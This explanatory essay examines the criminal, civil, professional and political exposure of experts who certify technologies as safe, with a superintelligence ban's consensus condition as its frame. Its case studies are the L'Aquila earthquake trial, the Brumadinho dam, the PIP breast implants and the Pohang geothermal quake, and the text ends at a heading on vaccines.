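# Accountability and legal exposure of scientists who certify a technology as safe

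## What it means to certify a technology as safe, and what certifiers can lose

In October 2025, scientists, politicians and other public figures called for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Their petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, would keep the prohibition in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will proceed safely and under control, and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, released the statement on 22 October, and Bloomberg covered it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for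 a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also reported a poll in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Public buy-in therefore seems to depend, for many people, on what scientists conclude.

The drafters did not define "broad" or name a body to declare that the consensus exists. Past treaties offer little help. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at agreements on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer, and found none that set criteria for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose. Governments might turn to the experts behind the International AI Safety Report, a recurring review of the evidence on general-purpose AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They might also turn to the Independent International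 Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body that the General Assembly established in August 2025, according to the United Nations.

Scientists who declare something safe can face prosecution, lawsuits, dismissal or public disgrace if harm follows. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter over their advice before the L'Aquila earthquake, though an appeal court later acquitted them. If fear of this makes experts unwilling to certify a technology as safe, a prohibition that can be lifted only with their consensus could last indefinitely, whatever the state of the science.

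### Certifying and assessing

Certifying a technology means stating, with authority others rely on, that it is safe enough to build or use, whereas assessing it means reporting evidence and probabilities of harm without declaring it acceptable. A mechanic who signs a car's annual roadworthiness certificate is certifying, because the owner then drives the car without checking the brakes again. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain is assessing, because listeners still decide for themselves whether to take an umbrella.

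Assessing a risk and certifying a technology as safe expose a person to blame in different ways. One rainy day does not prove a forecaster wrong for giving a 30% chance of rain, since only a long run of forecasts could do that, but a single crash caused by worn brakes can discredit the mechanic who certified the car. Certifying, unlike assessing, also requires judging how much risk is acceptable, which evidence alone cannot settle.

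This second point came up early in the argument over the Statement. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to what he called its "until proven safe" clause. He said he would have kept quiet about a call never to build superintelligence, but could not see how existing research would proceed in practice under a conditional ban. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised because he had assumed that the drafters meant the condition as a concession to people like Ball. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, collected the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He had signed the Statement, but he doubted that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. He argued that people instead reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most other technologies. If he is right, a consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely" must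 include agreement on what level of risk to accept, and the scientists who declare that consensus will be certifying that the risk is acceptable.

An assessment can also become a certificate. Finke considers a treaty under which a council of experts would estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe such as human extinction over, say, 25 years, with the agreement and without it. On its own, that estimate is an assessment. Once the treaty ties the end of the restrictions to the estimate, the experts know which figures will end them, and the estimate works as a certificate even if nobody has written the word "safe". In an alternative from the same paper, the council judges whether researchers have solved a list of specific problems, much as mathematicians judge claims to the Millennium Prizes. The experts would then vouch for something narrower, and the states that drew up the list would be responsible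 for judging that solving those problems is enough. Finke cautions that none of the candidate conditions would by itself remove the risks of AI.

### Wrong clearance and wrong refusal

A certifier can make two kinds of error. A wrong clearance certifies a technology that then causes harm, and a wrong refusal withholds certification from one that would have been safe. Under a treaty limiting AI, according to Finke, states could relax the limits before anyone has dealt with the risks, or keep them after the risks are gone. Companies with money at stake would work to satisfy the condition for relaxing the limits, whatever its intent, while other actors might spend resources to keep the limits in force after safe development had become possible.

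The victims of a wrong clearance are easier to identify than the victims of a wrong refusal. When a certified bridge falls, investigators can list the dead, relatives can hire lawyers, and a court can trace the collapse to whoever signed the certification. When a regulator turns down a medicine that would have worked, some patients die who would have lived, but nobody can tell which ones, and their families attribute the deaths to the disease. Because nobody then uses the medicine, there is also no record of safe use to show that the refusal was a mistake.

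People harmed by slow drug approval can sometimes make that harm very visible, as AIDS activists in the United States did in the 1980s. They knew they were ill and which drugs they were waiting for. A refusal to certify superintelligence would also have loud opponents, mainly the companies that had hoped to sell it. But the people it might have cured of a disease twenty years later could not organise in the same way, because they would not know who they were.

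A certifier who thought only of personal exposure would therefore lean towards refusal. The usual name for the result is a defensive decision, a choice that protects the decision-maker from blame though another would serve the public better. Legislators can push against this by requiring reasons on both sides. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a British campaign group's draft law, contains an example, although it bans superintelligence with no condition for lifting the ban. The draft requires a minister to prescribe precautions for AI developers and first to give Parliament the grounds for thinking them adequate. The minister must also show that they restrict no more than the threats require, which puts the cost of excessive caution on the record. (The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the bill, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes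 it as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law.)

### The forms of exposure

Exposure here means the liberty, money, position or reputation that a certifier can lose after a wrong judgment. Different parties bear these four main forms of exposure.

| Form | What is at stake | Who brings it about | Who usually bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Liberty, a criminal record | Prosecutors | The individual; in some countries organisations can also face charges |
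| Civil | Damages and legal costs | Injured people and their relatives | Often the institution, its insurer or the state; otherwise the individual |
| Professional | Job, licence, standing among peers | Employers, licensing bodies, colleagues | The individual |
| Political | Office, budget, mandate, public trust | Ministers, legislators, voters, the press | The institution, its head and the government that relied on it |

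A state can give its scientific advisers an indemnity, which is a promise to pay their legal costs and damages. Civil exposure then largely passes from the scientist to the taxpayer. An indemnity cannot spare a convicted scientist from prison, so a small chance of prosecution may matter more to an expert than a larger chance of a lawsuit that an employer would settle. The UK Government responded to the Italian convictions with *Scientific advice to government*, a note on the legal liability of scientists who advise ministers, which deals with civil and criminal liability under separate headings.

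Membership of a large panel offers some protection, since colleagues find it hard to single out one signatory among forty, but the Italian court convicted members of an advisory commission as individuals. Those convictions also prompted international work. Sgard (2014), speaking in Rome about the OECD's Global Science Forum, described a project on scientific advice that members had proposed in the month of the verdict. One of its two strands dealt with the responsibility and liability of advisers and of the structures they work in, and the project drew on interviews with more than 60 advisory experts, lawyers and decision-makers from 22 countries. The summary of the resulting report, the OECD's *Scientific Advice for Policy Making*, describes scientists as increasingly visible in policy-making and in many cases "increasingly vulnerable". This is a general judgment about their position, with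 no figure for how often they are harmed.

Campaigners and legislators now propose superintelligence laws with penalties aimed at developers. In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would imprison people who break or evade the ban for up to 20 years. ControlAI's draft allows sentences up to life imprisonment and treats anyone "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence as having committed it too. Read broadly, that phrase might cover an evaluator whose clearance let a forbidden project continue. To have a defence, the evaluator would need to show that they lacked intent, had no reasonable means of knowing, and took all reasonable steps to avoid contributing to the offence.

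### The question in two parts

Court records, experiments and the history of changes in liability can help show whether legal exposure makes experts refuse to certify. The answer may differ between a doctor, a building inspector and a panel of computer scientists.

Evidence about how certifiers behave cannot settle whether refusing to certify is a fault when the possible harm is extinction, because a defensive decision is bad only if another decision would have served the public better. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. It notes that society already adopts strict measures against risks hundreds of times less likely, with death tolls millions of times smaller. It also cites a 2023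 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Another reason for caution is that a panel can reconsider a mistaken refusal the next year, but might have no chance to reconsider a mistaken clearance of superintelligence.

Refusal still has drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities and might not hold. Leaders could one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence anyway against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. Further refusal might then raise the chance of catastrophe, so it would no longer be comparable to a regulator merely delaying a useful product. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post objected more bluntly, asking whether any technology, from fire to the mobile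 phone, had ever met the Statement's two conditions.

Relying on blame to keep experts careful is odd here, because if a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would remain to prosecute or sue. Certifiers can face legal consequences only for failures that leave survivors, such as a large accident or an economic collapse. Fear of the courts may still make them more cautious, but nothing makes that fear stronger when extinction is more likely, even though the risk of extinction is the reason most often given for the ban.

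### Four answers

One view is that courts should hold experts responsible when their carelessness hurts people, as they would anyone else. A structural engineer who signs off a dangerous building can expect this, and it is hard to say why a scientist who signs off a more dangerous technology should be treated differently. The strength of this view depends on whether judges and juries can tell a careless judgment from a careful one that turned out badly.

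Others hold that experts need protection, because those who fear punishment will stop speaking plainly or stop serving. ControlAI's draft reflects part of this reasoning. It gives whistleblowers immunity when they report offences in good faith, and one of its stated aims is that fear of prosecution should not deter people from reporting accidental results. It has no comparable protection for someone who concludes in good faith that a system is safe.

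Several proposals try to avoid this difficulty by having experts advise and officials decide. Sanders and Casar would give the decision to a new federal agency and confine outside scientists to an advisory board. The draft treaty in the full 2025 version of the superintelligence agreement has a technical body whose decisions could be vetoed by any member of an Executive Council, initially the United States and China. Finke would have an expert organisation propose the conditions for relaxing the limits and leave the states to accept them. If the states could not agree within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end, so deadlock would not keep the restrictions in place forever. Advisers already tend to see their role this way. In an article on the OECD's findings, Piotrowski quotes the conclusion that advisory bodies "usually consider that their role ends when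 the advice is provided".

The division of labour has two weak points. First, the scientists convicted in Italy were advisers, and that role alone did not protect them from prosecution. Second, the Statement makes scientific consensus a condition for ending the ban, and officials cannot create consensus by decree. Even Scher and colleagues, who leave the final decision to governments, list an established consensus on alignment methods (techniques for making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend) among the possible conditions for lifting restrictions. A minister who wanted to end the ban would still need many scientists to say something very close to "this is safe".

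The last answer is that experts' reluctance to certify is useful, since commercial and military pressure all pushes towards building. Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for a halt that could last decades, in case the technical problems prove hard, and from that standpoint a panel that is slow to sign does little harm. But scientists who hold back because they fear blame may go on refusing after the problem is solved, when those who were waiting for better evidence would be ready to sign. An outsider would struggle to tell these motives apart.

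## The prosecution of the L'Aquila scientists

The events that led to the Italian convictions began with a series of small earthquakes around L'Aquila, the capital of Abruzzo. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) dates the first of them to October 2008, while the prosecutors counted from December. Crispi's *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* reports about fifty tremors in January 2009, at least sixty in February and more than a hundred in March. Walls cracked, and public schools often closed as a precaution. Giampaolo Giuliani, an amateur seismologist, added to the anxiety by announcing that his radon measurements pointed to a strong earthquake, though geologists did not accept his method.

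### A phone call and a one-hour meeting

On the morning of 30 March, the regional civil protection office told the press that it foresaw no more shocks. A magnitude 4.1 tremor struck that afternoon. Guido Bertolaso, head of Italy's national Civil Protection Department, phoned Daniela Stati, the regional councillor for civil protection, and a wiretap recorded the call. He told her that her staff must never announce that no more earthquakes would come. He then said that he was sending the country's best seismologists to L'Aquila, that this was "more of a media move", and that "we want to reassure and calm people".

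Bertolaso also told Stati that the scientists would say a hundred magnitude 4 tremors were better than silence, because they released energy and so there would never be a big earthquake. This amounted to the same promise he had just forbidden the region to make, and the theory behind it is wrong. Each whole step on the magnitude scale represents about 32 times as much energy, so a hundred magnitude 4 tremors release less than 4% of the energy of one magnitude 6.3 earthquake.

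Four members of the Major Risks Commission, which advises the department on disasters, attended the meeting on 31 March: the volcanologist Franco Barberi, who was the commission's deputy president, the geophysicists Enzo Boschi and Claudio Eva, and the earthquake engineer Gian Michele Calvi. Giulio Selvaggi, director of the National Earthquake Centre, and Mauro Dolce, who ran the department's seismic risk office, came as invited experts. Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, represented the department. Stati and the mayor were also in the room, along with about a dozen officials. The department had faxed the invitations the evening before, and the meeting lasted from 18:30 to 19:30.

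Nobody recorded the meeting, and the formal minutes are dated 6 April, the day of the earthquake. Imperiale and Vanclay reconstruct the discussion from those minutes and the court papers. The scientists agreed that nobody can predict earthquakes, that the tremors were unlikely to grow stronger, and that they had done little damage so far. Stati asked whether she and the mayor should pay attention to the people raising the alarm. Barberi replied that no instrument could predict an earthquake and that the tremors had no predictive value. He added that L'Aquila lay in a seismic area where a big earthquake would come sooner or later, and that the only defence was to strengthen buildings and plan better. Nobody asked the regional officials about emergency plans. Stati closed the meeting by thanking the scientists for statements that would allow her to reassure the public.

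Most of this was assessment in the sense used here, because the scientists described the evidence and called a strong shock improbable without ruling it out. De Bernardinis went much further in an interview with a local television station and came close to certifying the city as safe in the scientists' name. He said that "the scientific community tells me there is no danger", because the tremors were steadily discharging energy, and he agreed that people would do better to drink a glass of Montepulciano than to worry.

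De Bernardinis gave the interview before the meeting. Some press accounts, including L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake*, reverse the order, but Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that he recorded it a few hours before the meeting and that it aired afterwards. The theory he gave was the one in Bertolaso's phone call of the previous day, and he could not have been summarising the panel's conclusions. Viewers had no way of knowing this. De Bernardinis and Barberi both attended the press conference after the meeting, and De Bernardinis did not correct himself there. Late that evening Barberi and Dolce each phoned Bertolaso to report that the meeting "went as instructed".

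On the night of 5 April two more tremors shook the city, at 22:48 and at 00:39. Many families in L'Aquila had a custom of going outdoors after a strong shock in case a worse one followed, but that night some of them stayed in. The magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32. It killed 309 people, injured about 1,500 and drove some 100,000 from their homes, according to L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024).

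### What the prosecutors alleged

The trial judge, Marco Billi, faulted the L'Aquila scientists for showing far too much certainty that the tremors would end harmlessly. He accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, but reasoned that if nobody can predict an earthquake, nobody can predict that there will be none. Many people still believe that Italy tried the scientists for failing to predict the earthquake. Scotti, in *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, went through the nearly 1,000 pages in which Billi explained his verdict and found no claim that they could have predicted it.

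Tribunale di L'Aquila's *Motivazione* (2012) reproduces the charge, in which prosecutors alleged that the seven men had made an "approximate, generic and ineffective" assessment of the risk and had given the authorities and the citizens incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information. As evidence, the prosecutors listed a series of statements, which included ordinary seismology, such as the remark that a run of weak tremors is no reason to expect a strong one, and De Bernardinis's assurance that there was no danger. The charge treated all seven as members of the commission, although only four were, and alleged that they had cooperated in negligence, so each man had to answer for all the statements.

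Prosecutors charged the experts and De Bernardinis with manslaughter through negligence, which requires no intention to harm. The prosecutors named 37 of the 309 dead, and five of the injured, as people who had stayed indoors solely because of what the defendants had done.

Billi held that the seven had broken a duty under a 1992 civil protection law. The law made the civil protection service responsible for the "prediction" and "prevention" of disasters, and defined prediction as identifying their causes and the risks and areas involved. He read this as obliging experts to assess the risk of an earthquake even if they could not predict one. The seven could have used L'Aquila's seismic history and the official 2004 hazard map, and a full assessment would also have covered the condition of the houses and the number of people living in them. Italy reworded the definition in May 2012, during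 the trial. Scotti thinks the new text would probably not have supported a manslaughter conviction, so the seven may have been convicted partly because the original definition was loosely drafted.

### Three judgments

The trial took 31 hearings over 13 months. On 22 October 2012 Billi, sitting alone, convicted all seven defendants and sentenced each to six years in prison. He also held them and the State jointly liable for large sums in compensation.

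The appeal opened in October 2014 before three judges. Lawyers for the state, which also stood to pay compensation, asked the court to acquit the experts, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila, Stato chiede assoluzione esperti al processo d'Appello*. The prosecutor, Romolo Como, insisted that science was not on trial. On 10 November the court cleared all six scientists. It convicted De Bernardinis over 13 of the 29 deaths then at issue and cut his sentence to two years. Citizens waiting outside shouted "shame" and said that the state had acquitted itself.

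Both sides appealed again. On 20 November 2015 the Supreme Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, rejected the appeals against the six acquittals, according to a statement by INGV, the national geophysics institute that Boschi had once led. The court also upheld De Bernardinis's two-year suspended sentence. By then the six had been defendants for more than five years.

The first two courts agreed that an official's words can cause a death, but disagreed about almost everything else. The table is based on Imperiale and Vanclay's comparison of the judgments and, for causation, on Crispi.

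| Issue | First court, 2012 | Court of Appeal, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the meeting | A proper commission meeting with a public role that everyone present knew about | Not an official meeting: it lacked a quorum and the normal procedure, and only gave advice to the department |
| Standard of care | A complete assessment, including weak buildings and exposed residents | No rule defined a proper assessment, and the scientists' analysis was correct |
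| Duty to correct public statements | The scientists had to correct misleading information from the department | Only the department answered for what the public heard |
| Proof that reassurance caused deaths | A theory from social science, with common experience as a fallback | Common experience, checked against evidence about each victim |

The Supreme Court reached the same result as the appeal judges but gave less weight to the meeting's irregularity. It held that the scientists had a duty to give sound technical advice whether or not the meeting was official. In its view, they had met that duty by using the best available knowledge, and protecting and informing the public was the department's job. The 1992 law required the scientists to pursue prediction and prevention but did not specify how, and the court would not convict individuals for omitting steps that no rule required.

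A panel that publicly declared a technology safe could use only part of this defence. It could still argue that it had relied on the best available knowledge, but it could hardly argue that informing the public was someone else's job.

The standard of best available knowledge also gives experts limited security. In *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive*, Notaro (2017) compares the ruling with an earlier one on the 1998 mudslides in Sarno, in southern Italy, where the Supreme Court had expected a careful official to imagine the most destructive outcome possible. Notaro welcomes the court's retreat from that position in the L'Aquila case, but he points out that the judges still counted harm as foreseeable when serious research suggested that it might happen, even if other scientists had not yet confirmed the findings. He expects this to push people towards extreme caution. In a field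 where most hypotheses remain unconfirmed, an expert could struggle to predict which ones a court would later call serious.

### How reassurance can count as a cause of death

Italian lawyers use the term "psychic causation" for harm caused by influencing another person's decisions. In this case, an official reassured residents, they decided to stay indoors, and their homes collapsed on them. The defence argued that the residents' decision broke the chain of causation, because adults who hear a reassuring message remain free to go outside. The courts rejected this argument. A message can cause people to act by giving them what they take to be a good reason, even though they still act freely.

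Causation was harder to prove, because Italian law requires a scientific law that connects conduct and harm or, failing that, a reliable generalisation from common experience. Billi accepted a prosecution anthropologist's theory of "social representations", which holds that messages from authoritative institutions shape how people behave. Legal scholars objected that the theory had no adequate measure of probability. They also found the reasoning circular, because the anthropologist had drawn his conclusions from testimony about the victims and the court then used the same testimony to confirm them.

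The appeal judges dropped the theory because nobody had properly tested it, but kept a simpler generalisation that people tend to trust public authorities who speak with scientific backing. For each victim, they then asked whether the person used to go outdoors after tremors, had heard De Bernardinis's message, and had changed that habit because of it. The first court had also considered each victim individually and excluded some deaths, including that of an elderly woman who used to sleep near her door during tremors because she could not stay outside for long at night. Her roof fell too quickly for sleeping there to have saved her.

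This method is fairer than blaming an official for all 309 deaths, but it depends heavily on memory. More than two years after the earthquake, relatives and friends described what the victims had heard and why they had stayed. They spoke with hindsight, and several were also claiming damages. Their accounts may well have been accurate, but the court had little other evidence to check them against.

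### Two readings of the case

The case alarmed earthquake scientists around the world. Ian Main, a seismologist at the University of Edinburgh, told Scientific American that the prospect of prosecution "would discourage giving honest opinion". The facts give this view considerable support. Selvaggi told the appeal court that he had shown a hazard map on which L'Aquila was purple, the colour for the highest danger, and that he would say the same again. Barberi had warned that a big earthquake would come sooner or later. The scientists had one day's notice and one hour to make their assessment, and no regulation specified what it should contain. After 309 people had died, a judge decided what it should have contained, at a time when hindsight bias would make the danger look more obvious than it had been.

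On this view, the first verdict was most worrying because it made advisers answerable for an official's words. Scientists cannot monitor every interview that ministry officials give, and if they risk prison for failing to do so, their safest course is to decline to advise.

Imperiale and Vanclay think that most academic commentary was too kind to the scientists. They see the meeting as a political stunt that used the experts' standing to calm the public, and they accuse some participants of "callousness and sycophancy". Engineers and officials had known for at least twenty years that many of L'Aquila's buildings were weak. Barberi mentioned strengthening them, but the meeting did not examine which buildings might fall or what residents should do that week. The appeal judges thought the meeting did not need to discuss a weakness that everyone present already knew about. Imperiale and Vanclay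 consider this omission the failure, because it was the residents who needed to hear about the weakness. They think the scientists escaped conviction only because Italian rules defined risk so poorly.

The evidence for complicity is uneven, however. The calls reporting that the meeting "went as instructed" involve Barberi and Dolce, and Dolce worked for the department. They provide little evidence about the other four, and the appeal court found no proof that the scientists knew of any plan for a public statement. Imperiale and Vanclay judge the experts by international guidelines on reducing disaster risk that, as they note, the courts never mentioned. Their criticism supports a complaint about professional conduct more strongly than it supports prison sentences. Stati told the meeting that she would use the discussion to reassure people, and a scientist who had just said that a big earthquake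 was inevitable had good reason to ask her what she planned to say.

If the meeting was a stunt, it was Bertolaso's idea. Prosecutors twice asked to drop the case against him, but victims' families objected, and the chief prosecutor at the appeal court took it over and sought three years in prison. The court acquitted Bertolaso completely (Blitz Quotidiano, *Terremoto L'Aquila, Bertolaso assolto dall'accusa di omicidio colposo*). The only person with a final conviction was therefore his deputy, who had delivered on television the message that Bertolaso had described on the phone.

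### Resignations and the Garfagnana alarm

Luciano Maiani, the physicist who led the Major Risks Commission by 2012, handed in his resignation in protest the day after the first verdict, as did other members. The government therefore lost experienced advisers before the appeal courts had ruled.

A clearer test of how the verdict affected warnings seemed to come three months later. Garfagnana, a seismic area of Tuscany, had felt tremors for a week when, on 31 January 2013, a mayor ordered the evacuation of a town centre. The alarm spread to neighbouring towns. Thousands of residents received advice to sleep in their cars or in schools, and staff emptied hospitals and care homes. No earthquake came, and everyone went home the next day. The area had suffered a magnitude 6.5 earthquake in 1920, yet its authorities had never reacted like this before, according to BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake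 no-one can feel?*

Franco Gabrielli, Bertolaso's successor at the Civil Protection Department, called the alarm "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence". His spokeswoman, Francesca Maffini, said that scientists who estimated a risk at between zero and 40% would now report 40%, even if they believed it was closer to zero. She blamed the trial itself more than the verdict. If she was right, the later acquittals would have done little to make experts candid again, since an expert who expects to win on appeal still faces years in court.

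The link to the convictions is plausible but weakly supported. Gabrielli and Maffini spoke for the department whose former deputy head had just been convicted, so they had an interest in blaming the court. Neither offered evidence that a scientist had exaggerated the danger that week. Stefano Gresta, the president of INGV, agreed that the convictions had made scientists keep more strictly to their results and interpretations, but also thought something had gone wrong in how the different authorities passed on the forecast. The BBC traces the escalation to a single tweet in which a council advised residents to sleep away from home. Mayors may also have remembered the 309 deaths more vividly than the trial, and would perhaps have been nervous even without a prosecution.

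The false alarm had few consequences for the people who raised it. Anne Thornley-Bennett, a resident of Barga, told the BBC that people there had not really minded. Council staff brought out hundreds of plastic chairs at two in the morning, and her children enjoyed themselves enormously. A mayor who compared that night with De Bernardinis's conviction would have an obvious reason to evacuate again.

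### Claims for compensation

The families did badly in some of the civil cases that followed the criminal acquittals. In October 2022 a civil court in L'Aquila ruled on the collapse of a six-storey building in via Campo di Fossa, which had killed more than twenty people. 95047.it's *Terremoto L'Aquila, sentenza shock* reports that the court assigned 40% of the blame to the builder's heirs and 15% to each of two ministries. The judge assigned the remaining 30% to the victims because she thought it careless to keep sleeping indoors after two tremors. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, per il giudice le vittime sono morte al 30%* (2022) also quotes her reasoning.

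Ilaria Rambaldi, an engineering student who died in that building, was among those the criminal prosecutors had named as induced to stay at home. Her mother, the lawyer Maria Grazia Piccinini, asked where her daughter should have been at 3:32 in the morning if not asleep. The civil judge treated staying in as the residents' own fault. That ruling concerned the building and not the commission, but it is in tension with the criminal judgments, which had convicted an official because his reassurance led some residents to stay in.

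The families of seven students who died when different buildings collapsed sued the prime minister's office, formally the Presidency of the Council of Ministers, over the reassurances. They lost in 2022 and again on appeal in 2024. The appeal judges found no certain evidence that the reassurances had influenced what the students did that night, and therefore no causal link. They attributed the deaths to the students' own imprudence. L'Unione Sarda reports that the families also had to pay almost 14,000 euros in legal costs.

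## Other cases in which a safety judgment led to court or public blame

The L'Aquila experts advised on a natural hazard, whereas many technologies need approval to operate. In Brazil, the owner of a mining dam must send the National Mining Agency a specialist auditor's declaration of stability twice a year, and must stop operating the dam without one.

### Certifiers paid by the company they inspect

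In 2018 a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, declared a dam at Brumadinho stable. The dam held back wet waste from an iron ore mine owned by the mining company Vale. It collapsed on 25 January 2019, four months after the declaration, and killed 272 people. Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026) includes two unborn children in that count.

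Engineers measure a slope's stability by its factor of safety, which is the strength of the material divided by the load pushing it to slide. At a factor of 1, the slope is about to fail. The declaration rested on a factor of 1.09, according to *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026), so the calculated strength exceeded the load by only 9%. Engineers often ask for about 1.3 against the kind of sudden failure that destroyed this dam. Readers who saw only the word "stable" could not tell how small the margin was.

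The subsidiary also had a commercial reason to sign. Estado de Minas' *Caso Brumadinho* (2026) reports that the claimants cite internal messages from May 2018 in which employees apparently worried about losing contracts with Vale if they refused to certify. The company could have lost business as soon as it refused, while a collapse was only a possibility. If the claimants are reading the messages correctly, the threat of legal action did little to restrain these engineers because they worried more about losing a client.

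TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility, saying that the dam was stable at the time of the declarations and that an official inspection in November 2018 found no safety problems. According to Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026), the German parent company says that qualified engineers in Brazil prepared the declarations without its involvement. It also argues that nobody has conclusively shown that the certification caused the collapse. The claimants reply that refusing to certify the dam would have led to evacuations, operating restrictions and public warnings. Their argument depends mostly on the evacuations and warnings, because halting work at the mine would not have strengthened the dam.

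The civil case is before a regional court in Munich, which follows German procedure but applies Brazilian law. Two municipalities and 1,456 survivors and relatives of victims are together seeking more than 600 million euros. The court scheduled three hearings for December 2026 to question two Brazilian engineers and one German engineer, and Último Segundo doesn't expect a decision until 2027.

Criminal proceedings have moved even more slowly. Brazilian state prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide in January 2020, five of them from TÜV SÜD. The case later moved to the federal courts, and no verdict has been reported so far. In Germany, a complaint accuses a TÜV SÜD manager of knowing about the dam's poor condition. German media reported that investigators first went to the company's headquarters for evidence in 2024, five years after the collapse. Prosecutors in Munich blamed the delay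 on the size of the case and the difficulty of obtaining and translating Brazilian documents. They had still filed no charges by the December hearings, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a press release from ECCHR, a human rights group campaigning for a prosecution. A ten-year time limit could end the German criminal case before trial.

TÜV Rheinland, a separate German company, certified the French breast implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). European law required a "notified body", a private company with state authorisation, to approve a manufacturer's quality system before the manufacturer could sell implants. The manufacturer chose and paid the notified body. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial gel before the auditors arrived. Hundreds of thousands of women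 had received PIP implants by the time French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

A French criminal court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison. TÜV Rheinland appeared in that trial as a victim. Civil courts then disagreed about whether it should have noticed the fraud. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a patient's claim in 2017, after the EU's top court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products. French courts reversed earlier rulings more than once, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held TÜV Rheinland liable for negligence over part of the period. Checking PIP's accounts could have exposed the fraud, because the company bought far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold.

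A certifier that approves a quality system has not promised to test every implant, and a determined fraudster can deceive a careful auditor. But patients and surgeons relied on the certificate because they could not check the gel themselves. A certifier can limit by contract what it vouches for, but patients who never see the contract will probably assume that it vouched for much more.

### Researchers who judged their own project

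A government-backed research consortium was developing a geothermal power plant in Pohang, South Korea. Engineers pumped water into deep rock at high pressure to open cracks, a method called hydraulic stimulation. A magnitude 3.1 earthquake followed in April 2017, but the project continued. On 15 November, a magnitude 5.4 earthquake struck the city, killing one person and injuring dozens. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Court clears geothermal project officials in 2017 Pohang quake case* reports 332.3 billion won (about $226 million) in losses and more than 1,800 displaced residents. In 2019, a government investigation concluded that the project had triggered the earthquake.

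When the Pohang team decided to resume work after a warning earthquake, it was judging its own project safe enough to continue, though nobody issued a safety certificate like the one at Brumadinho. In August 2024, prosecutors charged five people with professional negligence causing death and injury. Two were officials of the consortium's lead organisation, two worked for a state-funded research institute, and one led the research at a participating university. Prosecutors sought prison terms of one to five years.

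The prosecutors' most serious allegation was that the five had concluded internally that the project caused the April earthquake, but reported it to the ministry as an unavoidable natural event. They also accused the defendants of drawing up a poor "traffic light" system, the rules for when operators should slow or stop pumping as earthquakes grow stronger, and of failing to follow it. According to 경향신문's *수능까지 미뤘던 9년 전 '포항지진', 형사책임 첫 판단*, the defence replied that nobody had expected the November earthquake and that many scholars still considered it natural. It also argued that a court should not condemn a national research project based on science that was not fully proven.

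On 23 July 2026 the court acquitted all five. The judges accepted that the pumping had helped to trigger the earthquake, but they also had to decide whether the defendants' carelessness had caused it. They noted that the earthquake was far larger than expected from the volume of injected water and exceeded the predictions of the usual models. 김 (2026), in *포항지진 8년 8개월 만에 형사책임 첫 판단…지열발전 관계자 5명 전원 무죄*, reports that the judges found some shortcomings in how the team had followed its safety rules. They declined to treat these as criminal negligence because no uniform, established standard existed in Korea or abroad. They also noted that experts disagreed about the last round of pumping.

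A court that followed the Pohang judges' reasoning could rarely convict the pioneers of a new technology, even those who broke their own rules, because every new technology begins without an established standard. The trial judge at L'Aquila had taken almost the opposite approach and worked out for himself what a proper assessment should have contained.

The Pohang acquittals are provisional because prosecutors have appealed. They argue that the court, which accepted that the pumping triggered the earthquake, was wrong about both the facts and the law when it found no breach of the duty to manage safety (이, 2026, *‘포항촉발지진 관계자 5명 무죄' 불복한 검찰, "사실오인·법리오해" 항소*).

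The civil claims involve 499,881 people, about 96% of Pohang's population at the time of the earthquake. In November 2023 a court ordered the state to pay each claimant between 2 and 3 million won, but in May 2025 an appeal court reversed the award because it found no evidence of negligence by officials or the institutions involved. The claimants appealed to the Supreme Court, where the case was still pending at the time of the acquittals. After the criminal verdict, no court judgment still in force held anybody responsible for the earthquake, although investigators had identified a human cause. Mo Seong-eun, the head of a civic group for the victims, complained that the courts were treating the earthquake as if it were a natural disaster.

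### Officials and scientists behind a vaccine

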